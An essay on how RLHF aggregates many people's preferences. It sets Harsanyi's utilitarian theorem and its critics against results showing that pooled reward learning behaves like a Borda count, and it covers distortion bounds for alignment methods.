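# Serving many users without a single summed objective in AI systems

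## How one AI system comes to act on many people's preferences

Preference aggregation is any procedure that turns many people's preferences into one choice or ranking. Elections, auctions and committees all do this. Developers of AI systems do it too, often without using the name, when they train one system on the judgements of many people and then offer it to many more. These people disagree about what a good answer is. Developers usually handle the disagreement by giving every possible answer a single score and training the system towards answers that score well.

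A single score makes training practical, but it also lets gains to some people cancel losses to others. A system that serves a few users very badly can therefore score higher than one that serves everybody fairly well. Moral philosophers have argued for decades over when this is acceptable. Economists who study social choice, the theory of collective decisions, have worked out what various ways of combining preferences can and cannot guarantee. How their work applies to AI depends on the details of training.

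### From comparisons to a trained system

The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Nobody knows how to write a formula for a good answer, but most people can say which of two answers they prefer, and that is almost all they need to do for RLHF. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes three steps. Developers first train a language model that can follow users' questions. They then collect people's preferences between answers and train a second model to predict those preferences. Finally, they adjust the language model until its answers score well on the preference model. Ouyang and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, used this method to turn OpenAI's GPT-3 into InstructGPT, and later work largely follows their recipe.

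The people who compare answers go by the name of annotators or labellers. For InstructGPT they were few: *Structured Like a Language Model* (2022) gives their number as 40 and notes that OpenAI hired them through the platforms Upwork and ScaleAI. Each comparison yields only a choice, whereas training needs numbers. The Bradley-Terry model, a piece of statistics from 1952, supplies the link. It assumes that each answer has a utility for the person comparing, which here means a number for how well the answer serves that person by their own preferences. The chance that the person picks answer a over answer b then depends only on the gap between the two utilities:

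P(a over b) = σ(u(a) − u(b)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

When two answers have equal utility, a person has a 50% chance of picking either one. A gap of one point raises the chance of picking the better answer to 73%, a gap of two to 88%, and a gap of five to more than 99%. So people mostly pick the answer that serves them better, and they make fewer mistakes as the gap grows. Adding 100 to both utilities would not change these probabilities, so comparisons show only how much better one answer is than the other, not how well off a person is with either.

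The next step is to train a reward model, a learned function r that takes a prompt and an answer and returns one score. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) describes the fitting procedure. Developers collect triples of a prompt, a winning answer and a losing answer, then adjust r to minimize the average of −log σ(r(winner) − r(loser)). A comparison adds about 0.13 to the sum being averaged if the winner scores two points above the loser, and about 2.13 if it scores two points below, so the fit improves mainly by correcting mistakes of the second kind. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), which presents an open collection of such comparisons, builds its conventional reward models from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, with an added layer that converts the model's internal state at the end of an answer into a single number. It also trains generative reward models,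 a newer kind that writes a critique of the answer before giving the score.

The triple does not record who made the choice. The Bradley-Terry formula describes one person, but the fitted reward model has one set of scores for everybody, so in the pooled data two people who firmly disagree look like one person who wavers. According to Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, most existing methods assume that people's preferences are similar enough for a single reward model to represent them. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, give a hypothetical example of how much a pooled figure can hide. Two groups of equal size choose between two options, and the first option is chosen by 80% of one group and 20% of the other. A model that swapped the two groups' figures would still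 correctly predict that 50% of the whole population chooses the first option.

In the last step developers train the policy, the rule by which the system chooses its outputs, usually with some randomness. They maximise

average of r(prompt, answer) − λ × KL(policy ‖ starting model)

where KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of the model before this step, and λ sets the price of moving. The penalty is there because the reward model is only a stand-in for human judgement, and it becomes unreliable on answers unlike those that people compared. Without it, training tends to end in degenerate answers with high scores.

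RLHF has many variants. Direct preference optimisation trains the policy on the comparisons without a separate reward model, but Rawat observes that it inherits the same problem of whose preferences count. In Constitutional AI and related methods that use AI feedback, a language model makes the comparisons, which in Constitutional AI are based on a short list of written principles. AI feedback changes the source of the labels but not the objective. RLHF is also now only one part of what follows a model's initial training. Lambert places it beside instruction tuning and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, and says it mostly governs style and other subtle preferences that are hard to measure. Tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics problems with known solutions, can be scored without asking people what they prefer.

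### Whose judgement the score contains

In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) distinguishes three roles for annotators. They may extend the designers' judgement, supply evidence, or hold authority.

Annotators who extend the designers' judgement decide cases as the designers would if they had the time, and a designer who disagrees can overrule them. Coyne classifies InstructGPT's annotators this way. Its researchers wrote that they were "aligning to our preferences", and they counted it against prospective annotators if they agreed with the researchers less than 75% of the time. Annotators who supply evidence are more like witnesses. They may testify to a fact, such as whether a medication dose is right, or to what their community thinks, such as whether a phrase is offensive. Coyne's example is work at Anthropic in 2022, in which researchers mostly let crowdworkers interpret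 "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit. Annotators who hold authority, which a lone contractor lacks, resemble a small legislature, and their choices bind the company because of whom they represent. Coyne thinks such annotators have to be a random or representative sample of the population, and that the company probably has to consent to the arrangement.

Each role calls for a different way of handling disagreement. If annotators extend the designers' judgement, disagreement is noise and a majority label will usually do. If they provide evidence of what a community thinks, the reward model should preserve a 60–40 split as part of that evidence. If they hold authority, choosing a rule for combining their judgements is a question of fairness, and majority rule is only a starting point. Coyne traces some neglect of minority preferences to developers who confuse these roles, for instance by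 recruiting people to represent the public and then dropping those who disagree with the designers.

When annotators stand in for the designers, a reward model's score reflects the designers' view of what users should get, and a minority can lose out without anyone having weighed its preferences. Coyne classifies projects mainly by how their published papers describe them, and most of those papers date from 2019 to 2024, so the classification is weak evidence about what companies do now. Coyne proposes separate pipelines for separate qualities. For example, designers could decide on tone, while representative panels decide when the system should stay out of a political controversy. Coyne concedes that somebody must then set the weights between the pipelines.

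### When preferences have to be combined

Many disagreements between users don't need to be resolved. If one person likes short answers and another likes long ones, a system that knows who is asking can give each of them what they like. The main difficulty is that a single user rarely supplies enough comparisons to fit a reward model from scratch. Park and colleagues address this by learning a shared set of features of answers from everyone's data, then learning only a short list of weights on those features for each user. When one person's data is insufficient even for that, they sort users into clusters and fit one reward model per cluster. A user whose preferences differ from the rest of their cluster is then in the minority again.

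There is also a moral case for personalisation. Baum and Slavkovik (2025), in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, imagine someone who considers nudity wrong in itself and wants a phone that blocks it. Letting other people's views determine what the phone blocks would violate the owner's autonomy. They connect this to a condition the economist Amartya Sen proposed in 1970 that lets each individual decide some matters, whatever others prefer.

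Other choices cannot be made separately for each user. A system needs some default behaviour towards people it knows nothing about, and all newcomers get the same one. A refusal rule exists largely to protect people other than the one asking, so it would be useless if each user could set their own. Some single decisions also affect several people at once, such as those made by a self-driving car or a medical triage tool, both of which Baum and Slavkovik list among shared systems. An assistant can sometimes soften the conflict by reporting several views. If asked whether a city should expand its car-free streets, an example from Wu and Bodhwani, it can present the arguments for broad expansion, expansion with exemptions and no change, but the city still has to choose one. Wu and Bodhwani accept that combining many judgements into one signal can be useful when a system must choose an action,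 but they warn that predicting one user's wishes accurately does not show that a system represents the disagreement in a population.

It is hard to say how much of an assistant's behaviour is shared across users. Better personalisation probably reduces the part that consists of defaults, but it does little to reduce the part that consists of refusal rules or decisions that affect several people.

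### Combining views and adding up benefits

When one option has to serve everyone, developers need a way to rank the options. A social welfare function takes the utility that each person would get from an option, u₁ to uₙ, and returns one number W for that option. The most familiar is the summed objective, W = u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ. The average gives the same ranking as long as the number of people stays fixed. Rawat notes that pooled reward learning can behave like a hidden social welfare function, because developers' sampling of annotators and their loss function determine how much each preference counts, even if they never choose a welfare function. Pooled training may well maximise something other than the sum.

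The word "aggregation" covers two different activities. Preference aggregation combines what people want or think. Moral aggregation lets benefits to different people add up. Baum and Slavkovik quote the philosopher Iwao Hirose, who defines it as a "trade-off between benefits to a group of individuals and losses to another group", though they use the term more widely, for any weighing of morally relevant factors into one verdict. Either activity can happen without the other. A committee in which every member has a veto takes account of everyone's preferences but never lets one member's gain make up for another's loss. A hospital manager who moves money from one patient's operation to minor treatments for a thousand others, without consulting anyone, trades benefits against losses but doesn't combine preferences.

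No moral theory commands general agreement, so designers might aggregate people's stated preferences instead of their moral views and build a system to act on the result. Baum and Slavkovik argue that this relocates the moral choices rather than avoiding them. Someone still has to decide who counts as a stakeholder, how to elicit and measure preferences, and which procedure combines them, and each of these decisions affects what the system does.

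Their example of a content moderator deciding whether to keep or remove the "Napalm Girl" photograph shows how different procedures can reach different results from the same facts. They consider three factors: the photograph shows a naked child, it is in the public domain, and it is an important historical document. Keeping it does well on the last two factors and badly on nudity. Removing it does well on nudity, badly on historical importance, and is neutral on public domain status. Under a rule that counts the factors in favour of each option, keeping wins by two to one. Under a rule that considers only the most decisive factor for each option, both come out negative if that factor is nudity for keeping and historical importance for removing. A rule that lets any negative factor veto an option permits neither.

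The argument seems right, and Baum and Slavkovik's own definitions support it, perhaps more than they intended. One of their minimal conditions on any way of combining moral values is that adding a positive value must raise the result. Applied to people, this means that each additional person who benefits always makes a difference, which is close to what the philosopher John Taurek disputed in 1977 when he asked whether the numbers should count. Baum and Slavkovik acknowledge his challenge but keep the condition. There is still a point in consulting people, and they do not suggest otherwise. They demand that designers state their assumptions openly and leave them open to revision.

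Summing utilities assumes that treating people equally means giving everyone's utility the same weight, so the total stays the same if two people swap places. This is a real form of equal treatment, but equal standing requires more. On the idea of equal standing, whoever makes the choice owes each person a justification individually, because a person is more than a place where utility occurs. T. M. Scanlon built a moral theory around justification to each person. The dispute is over whether a high total, which is a fact about the group, can also justify the choice to the person who lost.

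### A numerical example and a test

Suppose a hundred people share one assistant, which posts its answers in a channel they all read. Ninety of them like dense technical answers, which the other ten can barely follow. The developer can train one of three policies: policy A writes dense technical answers, policy C writes plainly, and policy B is a compromise between the two.

| Policy | Utility of each of 90 majority users | Utility of each of 10 minority users | Total | Average |
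|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 1 | 820 | 8.2 |
| B | 8 | 6 | 780 | 7.8 |
| C | 7 | 7 | 700 | 7.0 |

The total for A is 90 × 9 + 10 × 1 = 820, and the other totals are calculated the same way. The utilities are stipulated, and they rest on the strong assumption that one point is an equal benefit for anyone. A developer could not derive such a table from any set of comparisons.

A has the highest sum. Compared with B, it gives each of the ninety majority users one more point and each of the ten minority users five fewer, for a total gain of 90 points and a total loss of 50. This ranking depends on the number of majority users. With fifty, A and B would tie at 460, and with forty-nine, B would win by one point. Each minority user would still be five points worse off under A than under B.

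The outweighing test for a rule that chooses between policies is whether enough small benefits to many people can outweigh a large loss to one. Under a non-aggregative principle they never can, and under some other views they can only sometimes. Under a summed objective they always can. If one person loses L and each of n other people gains b, the total rises once n is larger than L/b. Gains of one point each to six people outweigh a loss of five points, as do gains of a hundredth of a point each to 501 people.

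## The argument for adding up everyone's utility

Utilitarians hold that the best outcome is the one with the most total well-being, so enough small gains can outweigh any loss. This rule needs a defence, but for a long time it had only a weak one. According to *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, 2025), even John Stuart Mill and Henry Sidgwick assumed without argument that well-being should be added up. The economist John Harsanyi gave rigorous arguments for doing so in the 1950s.

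### What a sum does well

Summing never selects an option that is worse for everyone than some alternative, because the alternative would have a higher total. Some appealing rules lack this property. A rule that minimised the gap between the best off and the worst off would rank policy B, which gives each of the hundred users at least 6 points, below a policy that gave each of them exactly 2.

A sum also gives everyone's utility the same weight. The minority users lose 50 points under policy A, but those points count in full.

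A sum of utilities also ranks every pair of options, and its rankings never form a cycle. Majority voting can produce one. If a third of users rank three policies X, Y, Z, another third Y, Z, X and the rest Z, X, Y, then two-thirds prefer X to Y, two-thirds prefer Y to Z, and two-thirds prefer Z to X. Training needs a single number to increase, and a cycle like this doesn't provide one.

Other rules have most of these properties. Multiplying everyone's utilities together also gives a complete ranking, and as long as the utilities are positive, it never picks an option that is worse for everyone than another available option. So the argument for adding utilities needs a further reason.

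### Harsanyi's theorem

Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, found that reason in the way people ought to rank risky prospects. A prospect is a set of possible outcomes with a probability for each. The philosopher Hilary Greaves gives a modern statement of the premises (Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*):

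1. Each person's ranking of prospects, by how good they are for that person, obeys expected utility theory.
2. The overall ranking of prospects obeys expected utility theory as well.
3. If one prospect is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good overall. If it is also better for someone, it is better overall.

Economists call the third premise ex ante Pareto. Expected utility theory has four axioms. A ranking must cover every pair of prospects, and it must be transitive, so that if X is better than Y and Y is better than Z, X is better than Z. It must satisfy independence, which means that mixing the same chance of some third prospect into two others doesn't change which of them is better. It must also satisfy continuity, which means that if X is better than Y and Y is better than Z, some gamble between X and Z is better than Y and another is worse. Anyone who satisfies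 all four axioms ranks prospects as if they gave each outcome a number and compared the probability-weighted averages.

The utility numbers come from gambles. Ann's worst outcome has a utility of 0 and her best has a utility of 1. Another outcome has a utility of 0.7 if it is exactly as good for her as a 70% chance of her best outcome and a 30% chance of her worst.

From the three premises Harsanyi derived that the overall ranking follows a weighted sum:

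W(x) = w₁u₁(x) + w₂u₂(x) + … + wₙuₙ(x)

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk show why for two people, Ann and Bob. Write (a, b) for an outcome that gives Ann utility a and Bob utility b, and set W(0, 0) to 0. Now compare two coin tosses. The first yields (a, b) on heads and (0, 0) on tails. The second yields (a, 0) on heads and (0, b) on tails. Ann has a half chance of a and a half chance of 0 either way, and Bob has a half chance of b and a half chance of 0 either way. The tosses are equally good for each of them, so by the third premise they are equally good overall. By the second premise, a toss is worth the average of its two outcomes. Therefore

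½W(a, b) + ½W(0, 0) = ½W(a, 0) + ½W(0, b), and so W(a, b) = W(a, 0) + W(0, b).

The remaining step is to find W(a, 0). For Ann, utility a is as good as a gamble that gives her utility 1 with probability a and 0 otherwise. Bob gets 0 either way, so W(a, 0) equals a × W(1, 0). Similarly, W(0, b) equals b × W(0, 1). Writing w₁ for W(1, 0) and w₂ for W(0, 1) gives W(a, b) = w₁a + w₂b.

This version of the proof assumes that any outcome for Ann can occur together with any outcome for Bob. Other proofs omit this assumption, but then the weights are no longer unique.

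The controversial step is the comparison of the two tosses. In the first, Ann and Bob win or lose together, while in the second, one wins and the other gets nothing. A person who cares about inequality might well prefer the first toss, but the third premise makes inequality irrelevant unless it affects Ann's or Bob's own prospects.

### The weights and the meaning of the numbers

The theorem doesn't determine the weights. In the running example, where moving from B to A gains 90 points and loses 50, the two policies would tie if each minority user had 1.8 times the weight of a majority user, and B would score higher with any greater weight. To get equal weights, Gustafsson and Kowalczyk add a principle of impartiality: two outcomes are equally good if they differ only in who has which level of well-being. That principle makes sense only if one person's well-being can be compared with another's,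 a difficulty that also arises with bargaining.

The economists Amartya Sen and John Weymark also objected that the numbers, which describe how a person's good responds to risk, may not measure the well-being that utilitarians want to add up. Suppose the points in the running example measure well-being, and utility in Harsanyi's sense is the square root of well-being, so that extra well-being adds less utility the more a person already has. Policy A then scores 280 and B about 279. With a more sharply bending curve, utility = 1 − e^(−well-being), B scores 99.9 and A only 96.3. The sum of utilities now favours people who are badly off, as in the view that philosophers call prioritarianism.

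Greaves replies that "well-being" had no precise scale before decision theory. People could say that one life goes better than another, but they had no settled way to say by how much, and Harsanyi's gambles supply one. On her view, the quarrel with Sen and Weymark is largely about words. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, by contrast, leave open how utility relates to well-being. They take the theorem to show that attitudes to risk and inequality go together, so if it is good for a person to be cautious with their own well-being, it is good overall to favour the worse off.

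Neither gap changes the result of the outweighing test, as long as everyone has equal weight and each person who benefits gains at least some fixed amount of utility. Even with the sharply bending curve, A would overtake B again if the channel had about 17,000 majority users and the same ten minority users.

### Choosing without knowing who you will be

Harsanyi's other main argument starts from impartiality. He imagines an observer who has an equal chance of taking the place of anyone affected, with that person's tastes and circumstances. If the observer obeys expected utility theory and, when imagining life in Ann's place, ranks prospects by how good they would be for Ann, then the observer ranks outcomes by everyone's average utility. In the running example, the observer chooses A, which has the highest average, and accepts a one-in-ten risk of ending up with 1 point.

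The political philosopher John Rawls also used a veil of ignorance but arrived at different principles, among them priority to the worst off. *A Theory of Justice* (Rawls, 1999; first published in 1971) gives several reasons for rejecting average utility. People behind the veil have no evidence about who they will be, so they can assign equal probabilities only by assuming that unknown possibilities are equally likely. The average also combines values from different points of view. A gambler normally values every outcome by their own aims, but someone averaging utility behind the veil values each position by the aims of whoever occupies it, and seems to have no aims of their own. Lastly, people must be able to keep the agreement they make, and Rawls doubts that anyone could promise in good faith to accept a lifelong loss of freedom because others gained more from it.

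The complaint about probabilities is the weakest of these. Harsanyi stipulates equal chances to express impartiality, so he doesn't need evidence for them. The complaint about a missing point of view is harder to answer, because a reply would have to explain how anyone could place the satisfaction of opposed aims on one scale. The point about promises matters more when the stakes are higher. Rawls was writing about basic liberties and the course of whole lives, while most people could put up with a channel full of answers that are hard to read. A system that decided who received medical care would be closer to the cases he had in mind.

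### Doubts about the premises

In 1967 the economist Peter Diamond argued that a fair lottery can be better than any of its outcomes. Suppose a hospital has one dose of a drug that would benefit Ann and Bob equally, and giving it to either of them is equally good. The independence axiom then implies that tossing a coin for it is just as good as giving it to Ann. Diamond thought the toss was better, because it gives Bob a chance. He was objecting to the second premise, that the overall ranking obeys expected utility theory, since the ranking can violate the theory even if Ann and Bob each obey it.

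*Bayesian decision theory and utilitarian ethics* (Harsanyi, 1978) calls the disputed axiom the "sure-thing principle" and treats it as an absolutely compelling requirement for serious policy decisions. A more conciliatory reply is to count unfairness as part of the outcome. Losing without a draw is then worse for Bob than losing after one, so the example no longer contradicts the axiom. But utilities must then reflect how a decision was made as well as what people receive, and a table of final benefits is no longer enough to apply the rule. Diamond's example is persuasive for ties between equal claims, but it doesn't show that ninety small gains cannot outweigh ten large losses.

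Ex ante Pareto is contentious when everyone prefers a gamble that someone is bound to lose. Suppose one policy gives two users 5 points each, and another tosses a coin to decide which of them gets 12 points and which gets nothing. Each user's expected utility is 6 under the gamble, so both prefer it. An AI designer who gave enough weight to equality would choose the safe policy anyway. The essay *Harsanyi’s Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV* takes this as a reason to keep any separate term for equality out of an AI system's objective. Greaves reports the opposite response, that anyone who thinks equality matters in itself has a principled reason to reject ex ante Pareto. The two users agree only because neither knows who will lose, and the loser would object once the coin landed.

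The premise also requires people to agree about probabilities. Two users who are each sure of winning a bet may both want an assistant to arrange it, but they agree only because they disagree about the facts. Mongin and Pivato (2018) explain that Harsanyi's results do not extend from risk, where the probabilities are known, to uncertainty, where they are not. That is a serious restriction for a system whose users disagree about facts as well as tastes.

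### The theorem as a guide for AI

Some AI researchers have used the theorem to argue that a system serving many people should maximise a weighted sum of their utilities. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) rejects that use on foundational, practical and political grounds.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also challenge the argument's foundational premises. People often cannot rank two options, for instance when the options serve values that they have no way of trading off. A person with gaps like these has no utility function to add. The researchers also argue that rational agents need not obey expected utility theory, and that comparing benefits across people needs a moral justification that utility theory cannot give. A developer must still choose some default when users cannot rank the alternatives, but that does not settle whether to choose by adding.

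The practical criticism is that the preferences developers collect may be the wrong thing to add. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues imagine a survey in which most users say they would enjoy a model that can generate copyrighted short stories. The answers are good evidence of immediate enjoyment but poor evidence of what the system should do, all things considered. Similarly, if most annotators are insensitive to some form of discrimination, a system trained on their judgements of harm will probably cause harm. The paper suggests that copyright holders might have a veto, or that the people most exposed to a harm might do the labelling, partly because they tend to know more about it. A utilitarian could accept all of this, because a rule that doesn't add up preferences may sometimes be the best way to raise total utility. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues themselves distinguish the procedure a system follows from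 the standard that makes its results good.

They aim their political criticism at the project of building a single powerful system to infer and satisfy the preferences of all humanity. They think that the computation would be intractable, that no developer with a realistic chance of building such a system would have the incentive to make it impartial, and that the attempt would risk centralising immense power. These are good reasons to distrust that project, but they have little bearing on a company choosing one default for a hundred known users.

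The paper proposes replacing aggregate preferences with norms that stakeholders negotiate for each kind of system and that each stakeholder has reason to accept. When stakeholders can't reach real agreement, it would sometimes use the norms they would hypothetically agree on. For the shared assistant, somebody would still have to work out what ninety majority users and ten minority users would agree to, which requires a theory of fair agreement. The paper describes itself as a broad critical review and does not claim a decisive argument for any one thesis.

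### Separate persons

Rawls's best-known objection to adding up everyone's utility is that utilitarianism "does not take seriously the distinction between persons." Nearly everyone accepts that a person may take a loss now for the sake of a larger gain later. Rawls argues that classical utilitarianism applies the same reasoning to a whole society. It imagines an impartial spectator who feels everyone's desires as if they were his own and organises them into a single system. Once the spectator has merged many people into one, setting one person's loss against another's gain looks like ordinary prudence.

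The running example illustrates his point. A reader might receive a hundred answers over a year, ninety of them on subjects she knows well. If she chooses style A over style B, she gains one point on each of the ninety and loses five on each of the other ten, so she ends the year 40 points ahead. If the hundred answers go to a hundred different people, the total is still 40, but no one person gains that much. Each minority user loses five points, and the majority's gains don't compensate them.

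Thomas Nagel and Robert Nozick made similar points. Nagel argued in 1970 that giving up one person's happiness for another's is very different from giving up one satisfaction for another within a single life. Nozick wrote in 1974 that there are only individual people, and no social entity that could undergo a sacrifice for its own good. Using one person for the benefit of others, he argued, benefits only those others. He concluded that there are strict limits on what anyone may do to a person. His argument applies less clearly to the shared assistant, because a developer who picks A serves the minority users badly but doesn't obviously use them.

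Ikeda (2010), in *ロールズの功利主義批判と「人格の区分の重視」*, reads Rawls's objection as a point about justification rather than a plea for a more equal distribution. On this reading, utilitarianism treats people as containers for satisfaction, whereas common-sense morality lets each person demand reasons that make sense from their own standpoint. Scanlon's moral theory develops this demand by letting people object to a principle only on their own behalf and weighing their objections one at a time, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractualism* explains. Respecting separate persons, in this sense, means respecting their equal standing, and a total of everyone's utility cannot provide the justification that each person is owed.

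The philosopher Richard Chappell (2025) reverses the charge in *Separate people have independent value*, arguing that only views that add up people's well-being treat each person as mattering independently. To value people separately, he says, is to have a distinct desire for each person's well-being, for that person's own sake. Distinct desires add up, so someone who wants a walk today and a dessert tomorrow would rather have both than just one. If getting the walk made the dessert pointless, that would suggest the person had only wanted one thing, such as a treat of some kind. In the same way, someone who cares about five people separately finds five deaths worse than one, because five desires go unfulfilled.

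Chappell contrasts Aggregating Amy, who wants each person to flourish, with Generic Jim, who wants only that the worst-off position be as good as possible. Jim therefore stops caring about one person's suffering as soon as he finds somebody worse off. Amy seems the better person, and Chappell thinks she also shows more respect for separate people. He concedes to Rawls that a utilitarian whose only desire was for a large total would treat people like banknotes, replaceable without regret. But Amy feels a distinct loss for each person who is harmed, even when she is sure that she chose rightly.

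But Jim is easy to argue against because his rule is maximin, and other views that resist trading don't share his indifference. Under leximin, which compares the second worst off when the worst off are tied, and then the third, every additional victim counts. Leximin still rules out imposing a large loss on one person for the sake of small gains to many if that person would end up worst off. The main premise of Harsanyi's third argument for summing is separability, the principle that when a choice affects only two people, everyone else's situation makes no difference to which option is better. As Gustafsson and Kowalczyk present it, the proof also needs a form of continuity, so that a tiny change in what people get can't abruptly reverse a ranking. Leximin satisfies separability but not continuity, since the smallest loss to the worst-off person can cancel a huge gain to someone else. Independent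 concern for each person therefore doesn't lead to summing by itself.

Chappell answers the charge that anyone who adds up utility must see people as interchangeable containers, but he doesn't meet the demand for justification. Amy would choose policy A and be sorry about ten separate losses, but the only reason she could give a minority user is that ninety other people each gained a point. Chappell would say that this is reason enough. He considers the claim that no number of smaller benefits can outweigh one large harm obviously false, and he sees no reason for a consequentialist to feel pressure to accept it. He is right that the claim doesn't follow from the mere fact that people are separate, so its defenders have to argue for it directly.

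## What training on pooled comparisons really maximises

Harsanyi and his critics disagree about whether a developer should maximise the sum of everyone's utility. Standard training on many people's pooled comparisons maximises something closer to a vote count than to this sum, and the option that does best in the vote can have the lowest total utility.

### Votes instead of utilities

Suppose 100 users compare answers X and Y. Sixty prefer X by 2 points of utility and forty prefer Y by 10. The sum favours Y by 400 points to 120. Now collect one comparison from each user. Under the Bradley-Terry model, someone who prefers X by 2 points picks it 88% of the time, and someone who prefers Y by 10 points almost never picks X. The expected share of comparisons that favour X is

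0.6 × 0.881 + 0.4 × 0.00005 ≈ 0.53

A reward model fitted to these comparisons gives X a lead of about 0.11 points, so training moves the policy towards X.

Y's supporters lose because a preference, however strong, can move the chance of picking X at most 50 percentage points away from even. A preference of 2 points moves it 38 percentage points, and a preference of 10 points moves it nearly 50. Each of Y's supporters therefore has only about a third more influence than each of X's supporters, despite caring five times as much.

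With more than two options, a reward model fitted to pooled comparisons ranks them by Borda count, a known voting rule, as Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning*. An option's Borda count is the average probability that a randomly chosen person picks it over another option. The proof assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn uniformly at random, and a reward model that can give any option any score.

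The reason is that, at the best fit, the reward model predicts as many wins for each option as that option actually gets. If option a has a higher score than option b, the model predicts that a will do better than b against every rival, and so win more often in total. Option a must then have more actual wins too. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) shows that the result also covers direct preference optimisation, which raises the probability of answers in the order of their Borda counts.

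In the running example, with ninety majority users and ten minority users, the vote and the sum both put policy A first. With seventy and thirty they come apart:

| Policy | Utility (majority, minority) | Total | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 and 1 | 660 | 57% |
| B | 8 and 6 | 740 | 54% |
| C | 7 and 7 | 700 | 40% |

Policy A now has the lowest total, but the reward model would still rank it first. With 100 users, A has the highest Borda count and B has the highest total whenever the majority is between 68 and 83 users.

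On the outweighing test, a pooled vote is also harsher than a sum on the person who loses. It takes six one-point gains to outweigh one person's five-point loss in a sum, but three are enough in a pooled vote between two options, however large the loss.

Limiting how much a strong preference counts has some merit. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to whoever has the most extreme preferences could be quite dangerous. The limit also stops a few people from dominating the result because they care enormously about it. But it applies equally to a fanatic and to someone with a great deal to lose, and developers who train this way usually haven't chosen it for either benefit.

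### When the vote departs from the sum

The two rankings agree if disagreement between people behaves like random noise. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved this, under a mild further condition, for the case where people's departures from the average utility are independent across options and have the same distribution for every option. Disagreement about small matters of style may come close to this case. Disagreement does not behave like random noise when an identifiable group loses heavily on particular answers.

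Their hypothetical example is an assistant that helps American students apply to college. Most of its customers come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an aid programme for low-income students, so their feedback trains the assistant to mention it less. This is slightly better for most users but much worse for the students who need the grant to afford college, so telling everyone about it would give higher average utility.

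Siththaranjan and colleagues also proved that the fitted ranking can differ from the ranking by average utility even when, in every pair, a majority of the feedback favours the option with the higher average. This can happen because the Borda count depends on how each option does against all the others, so the ranking of two options can be affected by the other options in the comparison.

Shirali and colleagues give an example with two equally common types of user and three answers. The first type gets utilities of 6, 1 and 4 from the answers, and the second type gets 3, 9 and 4. The second answer has the highest average utility, at 5. If the third answer makes up 2% of the answers that developers sample for comparison, training ranks the second answer above the first. At 4%, training ranks the first above the second. The users' preferences are the same in both cases, and collecting more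 data in the same proportions would not correct the ranking.

Training can also favour an answer that nobody likes much. In another of their examples, a third of users strongly want long summaries, a third strongly want short ones, and the rest slightly prefer medium length. Long and short summaries each have an average utility of 1.33, against 1 for medium. Medium still wins because it narrowly beats each of the others in the pooled comparisons. A compromise like this may be attractive if the aim is to avoid leaving anyone with nothing, but here it is an accident of giving too little weight to the two-thirds of users with strong views.

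To test this on real opinions, Shirali and colleagues used a Pew Research Center survey that asked 5,101 Americans how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase. They estimated utilities for Republicans, Democrats and people who identified with neither party. The Borda count ranked the third of the four answers highest, although it was only the second or third choice of each group. The fourth answer, "not at all likely", had the highest average utility. A modest change in how often each answer appeared in comparisons also changed the Borda winner. The problem can therefore arise with realistic patterns of opinion, but the utilities came from a statistical model, and nobody was choosing one answer on behalf of all 5,101 people.

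A voting rule also gives people reasons to vote strategically. Suppose a majority user in the running example wants A to win and sees B as its main rival. She prefers B to C, but if she always picks C over B, she lowers B's Borda count and helps A. An annotator paid by the task may have no reason to do this, but an organised group that wanted to change a widely used assistant might.

### How much average utility training can lose

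Economists and computer scientists who study voting have a measure for losses of this kind. Dai and Fleisig (2024), in *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF*, argued that it could help in judging reward models too, because research on RLHF had concentrated on predicting preferences for new outputs and had largely neglected how to combine preferences that conflict. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, worked out a version for whole training methods:

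distortion = the largest possible value, over all populations, of (best achievable average utility ÷ average utility that the method achieves)

A method with a distortion of 1 always achieves the best possible average. If its distortion is 2, it achieves only about half that average for some populations.

The bounds rest on several assumptions. Every user's utilities lie between 0 and 1. Users choose by the Bradley-Terry model, with the gap in utility between two answers multiplied by β, which measures how consistently users pick the answer they prefer. If a user would pick a worthless answer over a perfect one 1% of the time, β is about 4.6. The number of comparisons grows without limit, and developers draw the two answers in each pair independently from the same distribution. The analysis takes one prompt at a time, so it ignores errors in generalising from one prompt to another.

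Gölz and colleagues compare RLHF with Nash learning from human feedback, which trains a randomised policy that no permitted rival would beat in a pooled vote. For large β, the bounds are roughly these:

| Method | Distortion with no limit on moving away from the starting model | Distortion with a limit |
|---|---|---|
| RLHF | Between β and β²/4 | Can grow exponentially with β |
| Nash learning | β/2 | β/2 |
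| Any method, with one comparison per user | At least β/2 | At least β/2 |

When β is 4.6, the exact formula for Nash learning gives a distortion of 2.34, so Nash learning always achieves at least 43% of the best possible average. The corresponding guarantee for RLHF is only about 18%, even with no limit on how far the policy can move from the starting model.

Distortion rises as people choose more consistently because their mistakes carry information about how strongly they prefer one answer to another. Someone who wavers between two answers probably cares little which one wins, but a consistent choice could reflect either a slight preference or an enormous one.

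This is also why no method can beat β/2 when each user supplies one comparison. Gölz and colleagues imagine a small minority who get a utility of 1 from one special answer and nothing from the rest. Everybody else gets a tiny benefit from every answer except the special one. If the groups are the right size, each answer wins exactly half its comparisons against every other. The special answer has by far the highest average utility, but no method could pick it out because the data look like coin tosses.

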